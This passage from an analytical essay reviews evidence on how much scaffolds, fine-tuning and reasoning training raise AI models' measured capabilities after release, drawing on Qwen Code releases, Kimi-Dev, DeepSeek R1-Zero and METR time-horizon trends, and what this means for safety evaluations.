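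Average token use per task rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 across the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The standing instructions and tool descriptions had grown, and the model took more turns. In one release, which rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented tool outputs to the model, token use rose by 52% and the score stayed at 26%. The changes had passed all of the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

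Some of the 35 releases were probably better than others, but luck could explain a large part of the 16-point gap between the best and the worst. The two runs gave different results on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's average. With that much noise, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far when they argue that close agreement between the two runs rules out chance as the cause of the rises and falls in score.

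Scaffolds could still matter despite the flat trend. Each task had a ten-minute limit, and later releases took more turns, so the limit may have cut off runs that would have succeeded. Alibaba's engineers were also building a product for many users and models, not trying to get the highest possible score from this one model. Some of their largest changes added things like support for other languages. Releases with more new features tended to score somewhat higher, at a higher cost.

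The study is therefore strong evidence that a model doesn't get steadily better just because people keep working on the software around it. Liu and Han's test of a year-old release of Claude Code supports the same conclusion. However, the study can't rule out a jump in performance from a determined effort like CodeStory's.

A repeated measurement can also change for reasons unrelated to the model or its scaffold. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Someone who compared only the old and new figures for GPT-5 could mistake the change for a large gain after release.

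### What further training added

Fine-tuning has produced larger rises. In Pimpale and colleagues' simple loop, Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-72B, a model with public weights, solved 12.4% of SWE-bench Verified. A year after that model's release, *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reported that a coding model Moonshot AI had trained from the same pre-trained base solved 60.4%.

Some of that rise came from the computation Kimi-Dev used to check its candidate fixes against tests it had written itself. But after light fine-tuning on 5,000 public records of agent runs, it solved 48.6% as an ordinary agent with one attempt per issue, almost four times the chat version's score. The comparison isn't controlled, since the scaffolds differ and Pimpale and colleagues capped the number of messages, but those differences seem unlikely to explain most of a 36-point rise.

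This is close to what the worried side predicts. Moonshot, an outside company, took public weights and greatly improved them at a skill resembling a dangerous capability, long after the original developer could have withdrawn the model. But Moonshot is itself a leading AI developer, so the case doesn't show that a small group could do the same.

Gains from fine-tuning can be narrow. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned to fix software issues in an agent scaffold, on the new task of writing a missing piece of a program. The fine-tuned model beat the original only inside the scaffold, where it needed up to 75 steps to match what either model could do without one. A safety evaluator would have to test fine-tuned versions on the dangerous task itself, because a gain on a coding benchmark might not carry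 over.

Reasoning training is the clearest case of a large gain that nobody had yet used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated it in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the pre-trained base of its V3 model, mainly rewarding correct final answers. During training, the model's success rate on problems from the 2024 AIME maths contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. It learned to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work without a planner, a reviewer or human examples of how to reason.

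Whether the base model already had this ability depends partly on how the question is defined, since reinforcement learning can build new skills as well as strengthen existing ones. The important fact for safety is that the model could reach 71% after a modest amount of further training, and an evaluator using the prompts and scaffolds of 2023 would probably not have known this.

METR tentatively concluded from its GPT-4 result that it isn't easy to raise an agent's ability dramatically once the developer has competently trained the model. Six months later, OpenAI released the first of its o1 reasoning models. METR's conclusion holds for the techniques it tried, and it had warned that stronger results might be possible with full access to the weights.

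The early gains were much smaller on agent tasks than on maths. In Pimpale and colleagues' loop, o1 solved 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-4o solved 20.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, solved 33.1%.

There also seem to be limits on what training after the main run can add. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score that a model with a given amount of pre-training compute can be expected to reach after further training. It fits this ceiling to earlier models and checks it against later ones. The ceiling was fairly stable on four of the six tasks. A model's release-day score is a poor guide to its later scores where the ceiling keeps rising, so the risk of greatly underestimating a model at release depends on the task.

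### Compared with the pace of new models

New models have improved so quickly that most gains from scaffolds look small by comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

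A scaffold that doubled an old model's time horizon would equal less than four months of progress between models. To keep up with newer models for a year, the old model would need a tenfold gain in time horizon. No experiment on scaffolds has found a gain close to that size on METR's tasks, where Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over METR's own scaffolds.

The doubling time is a firmer basis for this comparison than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Uneven elicitation is another source of error. Starace notes that METR, according to its original time-horizon paper, spent two to three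 engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did lighter work on the rest. Such differences could distort a comparison between two particular models, but they are unlikely to produce a tenfold rise every year.

Results on SWE-bench Verified are similar. CodeStory reached 62.2% in December 2024 by using a large amount of computation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored 64.9% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. CodeStory's extra computation therefore brought that level of performance forward by about five months at most.

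In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple loop and 87% with the best elicitation, a gap of 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by then, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, far above the forecast for a simple loop. It scored 77.6% in the best of the scaffolds that Guo and colleagues list, somewhat below the forecast for the best elicitation.

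That comparison is imperfect because mini-SWE-agent allows many more steps than Pimpale and colleagues did, and models may have memorised some of the benchmark's solutions. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that reasoning training could make their forecasts too low. But they had expected better elicitation to still add about 30 points, and a year later models achieved nearly all of that gain without it.

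Gains in an old model can be dangerous even when newer models are far ahead. A model that is safe to publish because it falls just short of some dangerous ability needs only a small gain to reach it. Fast progress between models does affect which ones an attacker would choose, because someone who can get a newer model with public weights has little reason to spend months improving an old one.

### Where the worry was overstated

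Once a developer had trained a model well for agent work, better scaffolds usually added a few points or nothing. The larger gains, such as Claude Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench, mostly came from replacing a poor set-up with a good one that already existed. Warnings about scaffolds were right that people would find improvements quickly and cheaply, but they overstated what outsiders could do with scaffolds alone.

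Most of the gains with fixed weights have come early, contrary to the expectation that improvements would accumulate for years. CodeStory needed seven weeks, and 35 releases of Qwen Code produced no steady rise. For a model behind a paid interface, a thorough test at release, with a well-made simple loop and a large budget, is therefore more valuable than a large allowance for scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

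The worry about further training was justified. Reasoning training brought out abilities that existing tests had missed, and Kimi-Dev shows that an outside company can transform a model whose weights are public. A developer that retrains its own closed model can test the result before releasing it, but nobody is required to test a retrained copy of public weights.

Nobody has yet retested a 2024 model on held-out tasks with the best scaffold of 2026 and a large budget, which would be the direct test. Ben Sghaier and colleagues came closest, but they followed one mid-sized model for a few months. The experiment is also getting harder to run on closed models, because developers withdraw old versions.
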